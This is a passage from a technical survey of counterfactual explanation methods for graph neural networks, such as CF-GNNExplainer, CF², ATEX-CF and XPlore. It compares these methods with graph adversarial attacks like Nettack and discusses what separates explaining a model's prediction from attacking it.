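Lucic and colleagues also deleted the edges that GNNExplainer ranks as most relevant, but this often left the prediction unchanged. Even when they deleted as many edges as the motif contains, the label stayed the same for 55% of nodes on Tree-Cycles, 35% on Tree-Grid and 82% on BA-Shapes.

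### What the baselines reveal

Random deletion initializes the mask entries at random many times and keeps the smallest edit that changes the label. It found a counterfactual for every node on all three graphs, although the counterfactuals on BA-Shapes deleted about 500 edges on average. Every node therefore had a counterfactual made only of deletions, and CF-GNNExplainer failed on some nodes because its search did not find one.

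The same result exposes a problem with the models. Random deletion flipped every Tree-Cycles node that the model had placed outside the rings, but deleting edges can never create a ring, so the new label "in a ring" is generally false of the edited graph. The GCN presumably relies on something that often accompanies rings, such as how many links a node and its neighbours have. The counterfactual correctly describes the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it to explain what makes a node part of a ring.

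The other baseline removes every edge in the target's immediate neighbourhood, which isolates the target. On the two tree graphs, it did not change the predicted label of any motif node, probably because the nodes have no features. Without features, a GCN cannot distinguish isolated nodes, so it gives them all the same label. On these graphs, that label is evidently "in a motif".

If so, removing all neighbours flips the labels of exactly those nodes that the model had placed outside the motifs, and the share of unchanged labels should be close to the share of motif nodes. On Tree-Cycles, 46% of labels are unchanged and 41% of nodes are in motifs. On Tree-Grid, the figures are 61% and 58%. On BA-Shapes, 21% of labels are unchanged, which is close to the share of nodes in the middle of a house (23%) and to the equal share at the bottom. This baseline therefore mostly measures how common one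 label is.

Deleting more edges does not always bring a node closer to a change in its predicted label. On the tree graphs, CF-GNNExplainer can change the predicted label of motif nodes by removing a few edges, but removing all of a node's edges brings the original label back. A search that only deletes edges could therefore miss the counterfactual by deleting too many, so it helps that CF-GNNExplainer checks the label in every round and can restore edges.

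The original figures depend on the particular model being explained. Tan and colleagues reran CF-GNNExplainer on GCNs they trained themselves. It changed 75% of labels on BA-Shapes and 100% on Tree-Cycles, up from 61% and 79% in the original study. But it also deleted more edges, 5.8 and 3.4 on average, and only 67% and 87% of the edges it marked belonged to a motif. In the original experiment, 96% of explanations on BA-Shapes contained only motif edges, which could not have been true of the rerun, given the 67% figure.

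### Two graph-level methods moved to nodes

RCExplainer, by Bajaj and colleagues, trains a small neural network once and then uses it to explain any number of graphs, instead of starting a new search for every prediction. On molecules from Mutag, it took 0.01 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer.

The training relies on the geometry of the GNN's last stage. After the final message-passing layer and the readout, each graph is a point in space, and flat boundaries divide this space into regions whose points share a label. Bajaj and colleagues sample some of these boundaries and pick a subset that encloses many graphs of one class and few of any other. The small network then takes the representations of an edge's two endpoints and returns the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Its loss is

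$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}} + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{sparse}} + \mu\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{discrete}}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ is low if the selected edges alone keep the graph inside its region, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}$ is low if removing them moves the graph across at least one boundary. The other two terms favour selecting few edges and keeping probabilities close to 0 or 1. Because many graphs share boundaries, Bajaj and colleagues expect the explanations to change little when the input is slightly noisy, and their graph-level experiments support this.

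An appendix describes the node version in two paragraphs. The points in each region represent nodes instead of graphs, and the mask covers only the target's computation graph, which Bajaj and colleagues define as its $L$-hop neighbourhood. For a GCN, this definition leaves out the outer edges that affect the target through node degrees.

Bajaj and colleagues also change $\lambda$ from 0.1 for graphs to 0.85 for nodes, which they mention only among the training details. This cuts the weight of the counterfactual term from 0.9 to 0.15. In their graph-level test of different values, 0.1 lowered the model's confidence in the original label the most and 0.9 the least, so the node version is closer to a factual explainer than its name suggests.

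The main node results do not show whether RCExplainer still finds counterfactuals, because they measure only agreement with the planted motifs. Bajaj and colleagues also report how much removing the explanation lowers the model's confidence on BA-Community, a graph made from two BA-Shapes graphs, but only to compare different numbers of sampled boundaries. Against the motifs, RCExplainer's accuracy was 97% on BA-Shapes, 99% on Tree-Cycles and 97% on Tree-Grid. CF-GNNExplainer's was 96%, 94% and 96%, but Bajaj and colleagues copied these figures from the original paper because the method's code was not yet available. The two methods therefore explained different trained models, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

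CF², from Tan and colleagues, learns a mask $M$ over edges and a mask $F$ over features for each prediction. It minimises

$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \lVert F \rVert_1 + \lambda\left(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\right).$$

The first two terms keep the explanation small. $L_f$ is the factual part, which asks that the marked edges and features be enough for the original label. The counterfactual part is

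$$L_c = \max\left(0,\ \gamma + p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{next}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability of the original label after removal of the marked parts and $p_{\text{next}}$ is that of its closest rival. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, so the pressure to remove more continues until the rival leads by 50 percentage points. With two classes, this means 75% against 25%. The prediction term of CF-GNNExplainer stops at the flip itself.

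For nodes, Tan and colleagues replace the matrices of the whole graph with those of the target's $L$-hop subgraph and leave everything else as it was. They even keep $\alpha$ at 0.6 for both tasks, which gives the factual part slightly more weight. This table compares CF² with CF-GNNExplainer on the same trained models:

| Graph | Method | Removing the edges changes the label | The edges alone preserve it | Edges marked |
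|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 75% | 41% | 5.79 |
| | CF² | 77% | 68% | 6.21 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 100% | 32% | 3.44 |
| | CF² | 100% | 82% | 5.81 |
| CiteSeer | CF-GNNExplainer | 70% | 82% | 2.58 |
| | CF² | 71% | 95% | 3.18 |

Adding the factual part hardly affects how often removal changes the label, but it makes the marked edges far more likely to be sufficient on their own. It also makes the explanation larger. CF² is therefore much more useful for seeing the whole structure behind a node's label than for finding the smallest change that flips it.

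Both methods' formulas extend easily to nodes because a node and its neighbourhood form a small graph with one label. The formulas don't account for anything outside this graph, including any effect of the deletions on other nodes' labels.

### What deletion can and cannot reach

A deletion counterfactual identifies existing edges that the predicted label depends on. For a paper in a citation network, it might show that the model would have chosen a different topic without the paper's links to two others. This is useful for checking whether a model relies on edges that should be irrelevant. It is less useful as advice, since nobody can withdraw a citation from a published paper. Lucic and colleagues describe the suggested edits as candidates rather than solutions.

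An explanation that only deletes edges can never include an edge that is missing from the graph. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes both CF-GNNExplainer and CF² for this. If the other label requires more edges, as in a loan model that approves only applicants with more than three, deleting edges moves the target further from that label. If a node has no edges, there is nothing to delete, and a message-passing model labels it from its own features.

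Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit for a simplified model. They write the score of the current label as

$$s(v) = b_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} w_{vu}\, r_u,$$

where $b_v$ comes from the target's own features, $r_u$ is the support from neighbour $u$ and $w_{vu}$ is its weight. The label holds as long as the score is positive. They assume that all neighbours have the same label as the target and that none of them lowers the score. Each deletion then removes support. If $b_v$ plus the weakest neighbour's contribution is still positive, the label survives as long as the target keeps at least one neighbour.

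The proof does not cover the case where the target loses all its neighbours. With $b_v = -0.5$ and contributions of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, for example, deleting one or two edges cannot flip the label, but deleting all three can. If $b_v$ is positive, deleting all three does not flip the label either.

The simplified model also ignores node degrees, which can matter in a GCN. For example, suppose a target has a feature of −1.2 and three neighbours, each with a feature of 0.9 and no other links. The model is again a one-layer GCN with a learned weight of 1, and it labels a node "yes" if the output is positive. The target's own feature contributes −0.30 and each neighbour contributes 0.32, so the target's output is 0.65. The target and its neighbours are all labelled "yes".

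Deleting two edges flips the label to "no", even though all the conditions of the proof seem to hold, since −0.30 + 0.32 is positive. The deletions lower the target's degree from 4 to 2, counting the self-loop. Its own feature now contributes −0.60 and the remaining neighbour 0.45, so the output is −0.15. Deletion removes support from neighbours and also increases the weight of the target's own features.

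On real data, deletion often fails. Zhang and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on a two-layer GCN for Cora and found a counterfactual for 54 of 280 correctly classified papers (19%) and 76 of 220 misclassified ones (35%). This fits their argument, because linked papers in Cora usually share a topic. Most neighbours of a correctly classified paper probably support its predicted label, while a misclassified paper's predicted label is more likely to result from a few misleading links.

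Some of these failures may again come from the search rather than deletion itself. Zhang and colleagues' own method, ATEX-CF, changed the label of 70% of its target papers in Cora when it could both add and delete edges. When they penalized additions heavily enough to rule them out, it still changed 42% with deletions alone. That is well above the 26% that CF-GNNExplainer changed among its 500 papers, although the two sets of papers may differ.

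## Adding edges, and the line between explanation and attack

Some labels depend on an edge that is missing from the graph. Zhang and colleagues introduce ATEX-CF with an example from Loan-Decision, an artificial social network of 1,000 loan applicants. Applicants get a loan if their income is above 5 and they have more than three ties to other people. Alice has an income of 6 and three ties, so the model rejects her. Deleting a tie would only move her further from approval, but adding one would get her the loan.

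This rule allows any new tie, so a link to a billionaire would get Alice her loan just as well as a link to a colleague, but it would be poor advice. An explainer that adds edges therefore needs a way to narrow down an enormous number of candidates and a measure of how realistic each one is.

### How ATEX-CF chooses its edits

ATEX-CF considers deleting any edge within $L+1$ hops of the target. It takes candidate additions from GOttack, an attack method that looks for links likely to make a model mislabel the target. GOttack groups nodes by their role in the small patterns around them, such as the centre of a star, and learns which roles give a node the most influence on the target once the two are linked. Every added edge therefore has the target at one end, whereas a deleted edge may be several hops away.

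ATEX-CF's results depend heavily on the shortlist of edges it can add. On Cora, with a budget of five edits, it changed 69% of labels with GOttack's candidates, 67% with candidates from the older attack Nettack, and 46% with random ones. It changed 43% without any additions, so random additions helped very little.

Each candidate edge $e$ has a number $M_e$ between −1 and 1, which starts at 0. The search then repeats these steps for up to 200 rounds:

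1. Mark an edge for addition if $M_e$ is above 0.5 and for deletion if it is below −0.5.
2. Keep at most $\kappa$ of these edits, choosing those with the largest $|M_e|$.
3. Run the model on the edited graph and compute the loss.
4. Adjust every $M_e$ along the gradient, ignoring the rounding in step 1.

The search stops early once the label has flipped and the number of edits has settled. With the default weights, the loss is

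$$\mathcal{L} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}}.$$

The first term is the same as in CF-GNNExplainer and switches off after a flip. The second counts edits. The third is a penalty for implausible changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}} = 1.5\sum_i \frac{|d'_i - d_i|}{1 + d_i} + \sum_i |c'_i - c_i|.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the numbers of links node $i$ has before and after the edit. The clustering coefficient $c_i$ is the share of pairs of $i$'s neighbours that are linked, and $c'_i$ is its value after the edit.

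Neither sum would reliably discourage a link between Alice and the billionaire. The first sum is $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$ if she links to a colleague who also has three ties, but only $1/4 + 1/100 = 0.26$ if she links to a billionaire with 99. The clustering term depends on whether her existing friends know each other. If none of them do, her coefficient is 0, and a link to a stranger leaves it there, while a link to a friend of one friend raises it to 1/6. If they all do, a link to a stranger lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues accept that such structural measures miss domain-specific constraints, such as the rule that a paper cannot cite one from the future.

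Finally, a pruning step goes through the chosen edits, starting with the least influential, and drops each one not needed to flip the prediction. On Cora, this reduced the average number of edits from 1.71 to 1.62 and halved the running time to 3 seconds per paper. For one paper, the final explanation consisted of deleting one citation link and adding another.

### When an addition must succeed

Zhang and colleagues pair their proof that deletion can fail with a result for additions. It uses the same simplified model, in which the current label holds as long as its score is positive, and has three premises:

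- The score is a plain sum, so a new edge does not change the weight of any other.
- Some nodes that the target could link to have a different predicted label.
- Linking the target to any of these nodes lowers its score by at least $\gamma > 0$.

If the current score is $m$, $\lceil m/\gamma \rceil$ additions are enough to flip the label. For example, suppose the target's own features contribute 0.5 and each of its three neighbours contributes 0.4, so $m = 1.7$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, adding two edges brings the score below zero, whereas deleting two leaves it at 0.9.

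The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which assumes that effective links exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a graph may contain no node whose connection to the target would flip the target's label.

The first premise fails in a GCN. For example, in a one-layer GCN with a learned weight of 1, a target with a feature of 1 and no links has an output of 1. It can link to several hubs, each with a feature of −1 and a degree of 100, counting its self-loop and the new link. The first link lowers the output to 0.43, a drop of 0.57, so the formula predicts a flip after two links. The next four links lower it to 0.22, 0.10, 0.02 and −0.04, so the flip actually takes five. The first drop is large mainly because the target's own feature loses half its weight, which can happen only once.

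Zhang and colleagues also propose that the edges a successful attack adds resemble a counterfactual explanation of the original graph. To test this, they attacked 280 papers in Cora and compared the added edges with GNNExplainer's factual explanation of each paper's label after the attack. The 225 successful attacks scored 0.80 on a similarity measure based on graph embeddings, and the 55 failed attacks scored 0.39. This is weak support, because a factual explanation of the new label should contain the edges that produced it.

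### Results on six graphs

The main experiments compare ATEX-CF with seven explainers and two attacks, all limited to five edits per target. The table shows the share of targets whose label, as predicted by a GCN, changed, and the average number of edits in ATEX-CF's successful explanations. C2Explainer can also add edges, but Villia and colleagues point out that these must come from a larger graph fixed in advance.

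| Graph | ATEX-CF | Edges added / deleted | CF-GNNExplainer | C2Explainer | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 72% | 0.90 / 0.73 | 49% | 61% | 53% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 90% | 0.92 / 0.28 | 45% | 88% | 86% |
| Chameleon | 84% | 1.16 / 0.48 | 39% | 9% | 51% |
| Loan-Decision | 68% | 0.38 / 0.89 | 45% | 0% | 34% |
| BA-Shapes | 83% | 1.21 / 0.03 | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Tree-Cycles | 58% | 0.69 / 0.60 | 49% | 74% | 58% |

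The lead over CF-GNNExplainer is largest on ogbn-arxiv and Chameleon, at 45 percentage points on each. The proof about deletion assumes that linked nodes usually share a label, but in Chameleon they usually have different labels, so additions must be useful for other reasons too. On Loan-Decision, deletions outnumber additions despite Alice's example, perhaps because many approved applicants would be denied a loan if they lost a connection.

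Zhang and colleagues ranked the ten methods on five measures: the share of labels changed, the number of edits, the running time, plausibility, and fidelity, which here means the fall in the probability of the original label. They then averaged the ranks over the six graphs. ATEX-CF had the best average rank, at 2.40, followed by CF-GNNExplainer at 4.67.

The plausibility score favours ATEX-CF because it is calculated from the same penalty that ATEX-CF minimises during its search. Without that measure, ATEX-CF would still come first, with an average rank of 2.70, but the runner-up would be Nettack at 4.78. The two attacks also rank last on size, because they always make all five edits and nobody pruned their output. Nettack has the best average rank of the nine competitors on the share of labels changed.

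A further experiment on Cora charged $C$ units for each addition and one for each deletion, with a total budget of 20:

| Cost of an addition | What the budget allows | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any 20 edits | 70% |
| 15 | One addition and up to five deletions | 69% |
| 20 | One addition alone, or deletions only | 54% |
| 21 | Deletions only | 42% |

Adding one edge therefore gives nearly all of the benefit, as long as a few deletions can accompany it. Ruling out that combination loses 15 percentage points, and ruling out a single addition on its own loses another 12.

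ATEX-CF is not clearly better than CF-GNNExplainer at finding edges to delete, since the 42% in the last row is below the 49% that CF-GNNExplainer changed on Cora in the main comparison. CF-GNNExplainer scored much lower in the separate deletion test, but that may be because the targets were chosen differently.

ATEX-CF also works on models that use attention. It changed 47% of labels for a graph attention network on Loan-Decision and 44% for a Graph Transformer, while CF-GNNExplainer produced no usable results on either. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the softmax, which multiplies the gradient for an edge with attention weight $\alpha$ by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With ten equally weighted neighbours, that factor is 0.09, so CF-GNNExplainer's mask barely changes.

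### The attack as a search problem

That an attack can supply an explainer's candidates suggests that the two are looking for much the same thing. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack as a way to make a GNN mislabel a chosen node. For a model with fixed weights, the attacker solves

$$\max_{G'}\ \left[\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z'_{v,c} - \ln Z'_{v,c_{\text{old}}}\right] \quad \text{with at most } \Delta \text{ edits},$$

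where $Z'_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the target $v$ in the edited graph $G'$. The label has flipped if the result is positive.

A counterfactual search minimises the number of edits needed to change the model's prediction, while an attack uses a budget of $\Delta$ edits to maximise a new label's lead over the original one. If both allow the same edits, the smallest $\Delta$ that makes this lead positive is the size of the smallest counterfactual. An attack that always finds the best edits could therefore find that counterfactual by trying budgets of one, two, three and so on.

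Nettack is an imperfect attacker. It replaces the GCN with a simpler model that has no nonlinearity between the layers, calculates the effect of every allowed single edit on that model, makes the best edit and repeats. It keeps editing after the prediction flips, which is why it used all five edits in the comparison above. Its calculation does have one advantage over a gradient-based search, because Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient for an edge often poorly estimates the effect of adding or removing that edge, and sometimes has the wrong sign.

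An attack may also have to work after the model is retrained. The Cora model is trained on the whole graph, so an attacker who edits the graph beforehand also changes the learned weights. Zügner and colleagues report most of their results for this harder case. A counterfactual explanation concerns one trained model, so the model's weights have to stay fixed.

### Direct and indirect edits

Zügner and colleagues use the term "attacker nodes" for the nodes that an attacker can manipulate. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker manipulates only other nodes.

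They tested both on Cora with 40 targets in each of five random splits, all correctly classified by the simplified model. Each target's budget was its number of links plus two. For influencer attacks, they chose five of the target's neighbours at random as attacker nodes. After retraining on the edited graph, a GCN classified this share of the targets correctly:

| Edits | Still correct |
|---|---|
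| None | 90% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% |
| Random links from the target to nodes of other classes | 61% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% |

Carefully chosen edits to the neighbours did less damage than random links at the target. This is consistent with message passing in a GCN, where an edit at a neighbour affects the target only through that neighbour's message. On a network of political blogs, influencer attacks lowered the share from 93% to 86%, while direct attacks lowered it to 6%.

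The same distinction applies to explanations. Alice can try to form a tie of her own, but she can't act on a counterfactual in which her colleague drops a friend. It might still show that her loan depends on other people's friendships, which is important to know. CF-GNNExplainer and ATEX-CF both mix the two kinds of edit, because their deletions can fall anywhere in the neighbourhood. Neither reports how often an explanation consists only of edits at the target, which would help anyone hoping to act on one.

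### Attacks as baselines for explainers

If attacks and counterfactual explainers solve the same problem, an attack should make a reasonable explainer. Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (2025), which attempts to reproduce five counterfactual methods. For node classification, they compared Nettack with CF² and CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. They restricted Nettack to deleting edges within three hops of the target and measured how often each method changed the label at different numbers of edits.

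Nettack changed more labels than CF² when only a few deletions were allowed. Mohammadi and colleagues show this in a graph without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Of the two explainers, CF-GNNExplainer did better with few deletions and CF² with many. Their overall figures for the explainers were as follows:

| Method | BA-Shapes: labels changed | Edges | Tree-Cycles: labels changed | Edges |
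|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 61% | 2.39 | 79% | 2.09 |
| CF², default setting | 73% | 5.70 | 100% | 6.56 |
| CF², counterfactual part only | 72% | 7.76 | 100% | 3.60 |

The figures for CF-GNNExplainer are identical to those in the original paper. Mohammadi and colleagues say they could match those figures only after retuning the method. CF² was less stable, changing between 58% and 90% of labels across their reproduction attempts, depending on the classifier and preprocessing. A modest lead for Nettack on one artificial graph could easily disappear with another trained model.

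Limiting Nettack to deletions makes for a fairer comparison of search methods, but it rules out the edits Nettack uses most. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an average of 4.08 of its five edits on BA-Shapes were additions. It changed 64% of labels there, the same share as CF-GNNExplainer, which used an average of 1.33 deletions. On ogbn-arxiv, however, Nettack changed 86% of labels, compared with 45% for CF-GNNExplainer. Additions seem to matter more on that dataset than any difference between the search methods.

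### Intent, plausibility and the true label

Lucic and colleagues distinguish attacks, which are meant to fool a model, from counterfactuals, which are meant to explain it. They add that attacks on graphs typically aim to lower a model's overall performance rather than target individual nodes. Nettack, which targets single nodes, is a clear counterexample. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) presented an attack on overall performance in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* and noted that all earlier attacks on node classification had targeted single nodes.

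People's intentions differ, but the edited graph does not record them. An applicant who learns that one more tie would secure a loan can form a real friendship or fake one. Bajaj and colleagues warn that ideas from their own explainer could help attackers.

Work outside graphs supports the same conclusion. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and bound how far apart their solutions can be otherwise. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider the two formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the changes mean to a person. People can easily understand one added tie, but not a small shift in thousands of pixels. On that view, most edge edits could serve as explanations, including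 those that Nettack finds.

Plausibility does not separate explanations from attacks either, since attackers want it too. Nettack accepts an edit only if the distribution of node degrees in the whole graph stays almost the same. It may add a word to a paper only if that word often appears alongside words the paper already has. Nettack does this to avoid detection, whereas an explainer does it to find changes that could really happen, but both penalise odd-looking graphs. Nettack's degree test would probably not flag Alice's billionaire, and ATEX-CF's penalty does not either.

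That leaves the true label. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Freiesleben argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) that an attack must cause a misclassification, which a counterfactual need not do. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, make this idea precise for nodes. They compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that stands in for the truth. An edited graph $G'$ is adversarial for node $v$ if

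$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad g(G')_v = g(G)_v, \qquad f(G')_v \neq g(G)_v.$$

An edit is an attack if the model was right before it, the true label stays the same, and the model is wrong after it. If the true label changes and the model's prediction stays the same, Gosch and colleagues call the model over-robust.

In the loan example, the bank's rule can serve as the reference. These are three possible outcomes when a rejected applicant with three ties gains a fourth:

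| Income | Rule after the edit | Model after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approve | Approve | Counterfactual that agrees with the rule |
| 4 | Reject | Approve | Counterfactual and adversarial example |
| 6 | Approve | Reject | Over-robust model, no counterfactual |

The case in the middle row is both an explanation and an attack. It accurately explains the model, which evidently gives too much weight to ties, but it is bad advice for an honest applicant. The deletions that produced false "in a ring" labels on Tree-Cycles are also of this kind, provided the model had labelled the node correctly before.

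Many supposed attacks fail this test because they change the node's true class. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs using one probability for links between nodes of the same class and another for links between nodes of different classes. They could therefore calculate a node's most likely true class after any edit. For most nodes, a large share of the edits allowed by standard attack budgets changed that class. Every GNN they tested was also over-robust, meaning that it kept its original prediction after some edits that had changed the node's true class.

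This is because most nodes have few links. Nettack's budget for a paper with three links is five edits, enough to remove all three and add two new ones. If a paper's links are evidence of its topic, these edits may change the right answer, so a model that changes its prediction has not necessarily made a mistake. Zügner and colleagues compared the predictions with the papers' original topics, so every such change counts as an error in the 1% accuracy after direct attacks.

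The true label therefore gives the clearest line between explanation and attack, but it classifies individual edits rather than methods, since Nettack and ATEX-CF can each produce edits of both kinds. For example, an edit that moves a misclassified paper to its correct topic is a valid counterfactual but hardly an attack. Both methods can start from such a wrong prediction, because Zügner and colleagues allow $c_{\text{old}}$ to be either the predicted or the true class, and Zhang and colleagues count any change from the predicted label as a success.

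The test is often impossible to apply to real networks. Nobody can look up what topic a Cora paper would have had with different citations. One could argue that a paper's text determines its topic, so every successful edge edit to a correctly classified paper is adversarial. One could also argue that a paper with different citations would have been a different paper, possibly on a different topic.

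### How far the overlap extends to whole graphs

The link between the smallest successful attack budget and the smallest counterfactual also holds for graph classification, where the label belongs to the whole graph instead of a node. Direct and indirect edits are no longer distinct, because every edit changes the graph being classified. An attacker cannot change the prediction for one molecule by editing another unless the model is retrained.

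There is less experimental evidence for whole graphs. Mohammadi and colleagues compared GCFExplainer with Zügner and Günnemann's Meta Attack on the full Mutag dataset. GCFExplainer searches for a small set of counterfactual graphs that can serve many molecules. It did better on both of their measures, coverage (the share of molecules within a given distance of a counterfactual in the set) and cost (the distance from a molecule to the nearest counterfactual in the set).

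That result does not show that attacks are poor explainers of graph labels. Zügner and Günnemann designed Meta Attack to edit a single graph before training so that the model would misclassify as many nodes as possible. They did not design it to change a trained model's label for a molecule, or to find a few graphs that cover thousands of others. A better baseline would be the 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues, which Zügner and Günnemann describe as deleting edges to change the predictions of trained models, including models that classify whole graphs.

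The true label is easier to check for some molecules than for a Cora paper. In the subset of Mutag where nitrobenzene determines the label, breaking up the nitrobenzene changes the true label under the dataset's rule. If the model's prediction changes as well, the counterfactual agrees with the rule. If deleting a bond outside the nitrobenzene flips a correct prediction, the edited molecule is an adversarial example. Outside such subsets, a chemist could in principle synthesise the edited molecule and test it, as long as the molecule can exist.

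## Changing node features: the target's own and its neighbours'

For some nodes, changing the links alone cannot change the prediction. In the Loan-Decision network, Alice needed only a fourth tie because her income was already above the bank's threshold of 5. An applicant with an income of 4 and five ties needs a higher income, and one with an income of 4 and three ties needs both a higher income and another tie.

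An explainer that edits features can change the target node's own features, those of its neighbours, or features and edges together. These edits explain different things, and different people could act on them.

### Whose features change

In a table of independent records, such as loan applications, a counterfactual can only change the target's own record. In a GNN, changing only the target node's features while holding the rest of the graph fixed shows how much the predicted label depends on those features.

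In the three-paper example, the one-layer GCN labels paper *a* as physics because its output is $2/2 - 4/\sqrt{6} \approx -0.63$. Raising *a*'s own feature from 2 to 3.3 makes the output positive, and so does raising *b*'s feature from −4 to −2.4. The edit to *a* means that its wording is not biological enough to outweigh its link to *b*. The edit to *b* means that *b*'s wording leans too far towards physics. The authors of *a* could reword their own draft, but not somebody else's paper. (The edit to *b* also turns *c* into a biology paper, while the edit to *a* changes no other label.)

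Here the smaller edit is the one to *a*, but in a GCN the smaller edit can easily be to the neighbour. In one layer, neighbour $u$'s feature has $\sqrt{d_v/d_u}$ times the weight of the target's own, or 2.2 times for a target of degree 10 and a neighbour of degree 2. An explainer that searches all nodes for the smallest edit will then change the neighbour's feature. If that feature is a friend's income, an applicant can do little with the explanation.

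Such a result may still be useful to the bank. The bank's rule ignores the incomes of an applicant's friends, so if raising a friend's income changes the model's decision, the model has learned something that is not in the rule.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Neural Networks in Patient Outcome Prediction*, Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues change only the target's own features. Their nodes are patients, and edges link patients with similar clinical and molecular data. For each target, they find the patient with the most similar GNN representation among those with a different predicted outcome. They then copy that patient's values into the target's record, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes. If copying every feature doesn't change the prediction, the target gets no explanation.

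They tested this on 300 artificial patients with 150 features, 15 of which carried the signal. When they copied features in the order ranked by a random forest (a standard tabular classifier), 61% of the features in the explanations were among those 15. For DiCE and SingleCF, two methods that treat patients as independent, the share was about 10%, the same as picking features at random. Copying the features with the largest differences first gave only 12%, so most of the gain came from the random forest's ranking.

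On real data from 351 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease, the tabular methods changed around 300 of 600 features. The method of Chaidos and colleagues changed about 86 or 132, depending on the ranking, which is still many molecular measurements for a doctor to act on. Another problem is that the copying procedure leaves the edges unchanged. The edges come from the same measurements, so a patient whose measurements had really changed that much would have different neighbours.

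Researchers call advice on how to obtain a different decision "recourse". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that people seeking recourse change their features only indirectly, through actions, and that one action may change several features. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models these effects with a directed graph whose nodes are one person's features, so that an intervention on one feature spreads to those it influences. In a social network, the effects could also reach the edges. An applicant who takes a better-paid job gets both a higher income and new colleagues, but an explainer that penalises feature and edge edits separately would count this as two changes.

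Combined edits are clearly useful when neither kind of edit works alone, as with the applicant who has an income of 4 and three ties. They are harder to act on if the income belongs to one person and the tie is between two others, and the total number of edits does not show this.

For a graph-level label, there is no distinction between own and neighbouring features, because every node is part of the graph being explained. If the three papers form one graph with a sum readout, raising *b*'s feature by 0.53 or *a*'s by 0.67 flips the label, and only the size of the edit distinguishes the two. De Sanctis and colleagues illustrate a graph-level feature edit with benzene, which becomes positively charged when it loses an electron. No edge edit could express that change, since the atoms and bonds stay the same.

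### How XPlore searches

De Sanctis and colleagues built XPlore to delete edges, add edges and change features in a single search. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies its mask by the adjacency matrix $A$, so the gradient for an absent edge is always zero. XPlore drops the mask and learns the edge matrix itself:

$$\bar{P} = A + \varepsilon + \Gamma, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.1^2).$$

The small random numbers $\varepsilon$ give the absent edges slightly different starting points. $\Gamma$ is an optional matrix that lets a user favour or discourage particular edges. A second matrix, $\bar{N}$, has one entry for every feature of every node, and all its entries start at 1. Each round of the search has four steps:

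1. Turn $\bar{P}$ into an adjacency matrix of zeros and ones with a threshold, and add the self-loops.
2. Multiply the feature matrix $X$ by $\bar{N}$, entry by entry.
3. Run the trained model, and store the candidate if its label has changed and it is the closest one so far.
4. Adjust $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{N}$ along the gradient of the loss.

In the gated version, step 2 rounds $\bar{N}$ to zeros and ones, so it can only keep a feature or set it to zero. The free version uses $\bar{N}$ without rounding, so it can also scale a feature up or down or flip its sign.

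As in CF-GNNExplainer, the threshold in step 1 would normally block the gradient. XPlore gets around this with a common trick called the straight-through estimator. The model receives the zeros and ones, but the gradient is computed as if the threshold had left each entry unchanged. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heuristic and that their convergence proofs cover only the version without the threshold.

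The model being explained must also produce gradients for absent edges. *Graph Counterfactual Explanations via Gradient Perturbations* (De Sanctis, 2026), a master's thesis by one of XPlore's authors, explains that standard GNN software computes messages only along the edges it receives, so an absent edge produces no gradient. The thesis therefore passes every pair of nodes to the model and gives absent edges a weight of zero. For Cora, this would mean passing all 3.67 million pairs.

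XPlore removes the zero-gradient problem for edges but not for features. Step 2 multiplies each feature, so a feature that starts at 0 stays at 0. In Cora, XPlore could remove a word from a paper or give it a weight of 1.4, but it could never add a word. Many molecule datasets have one feature column per element, and there XPlore can't turn a carbon atom into nitrogen. It can only rescale the value in the carbon column, for example to 1.4, or set it to 0, which leaves the atom with no element.

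### Where the absent edges start

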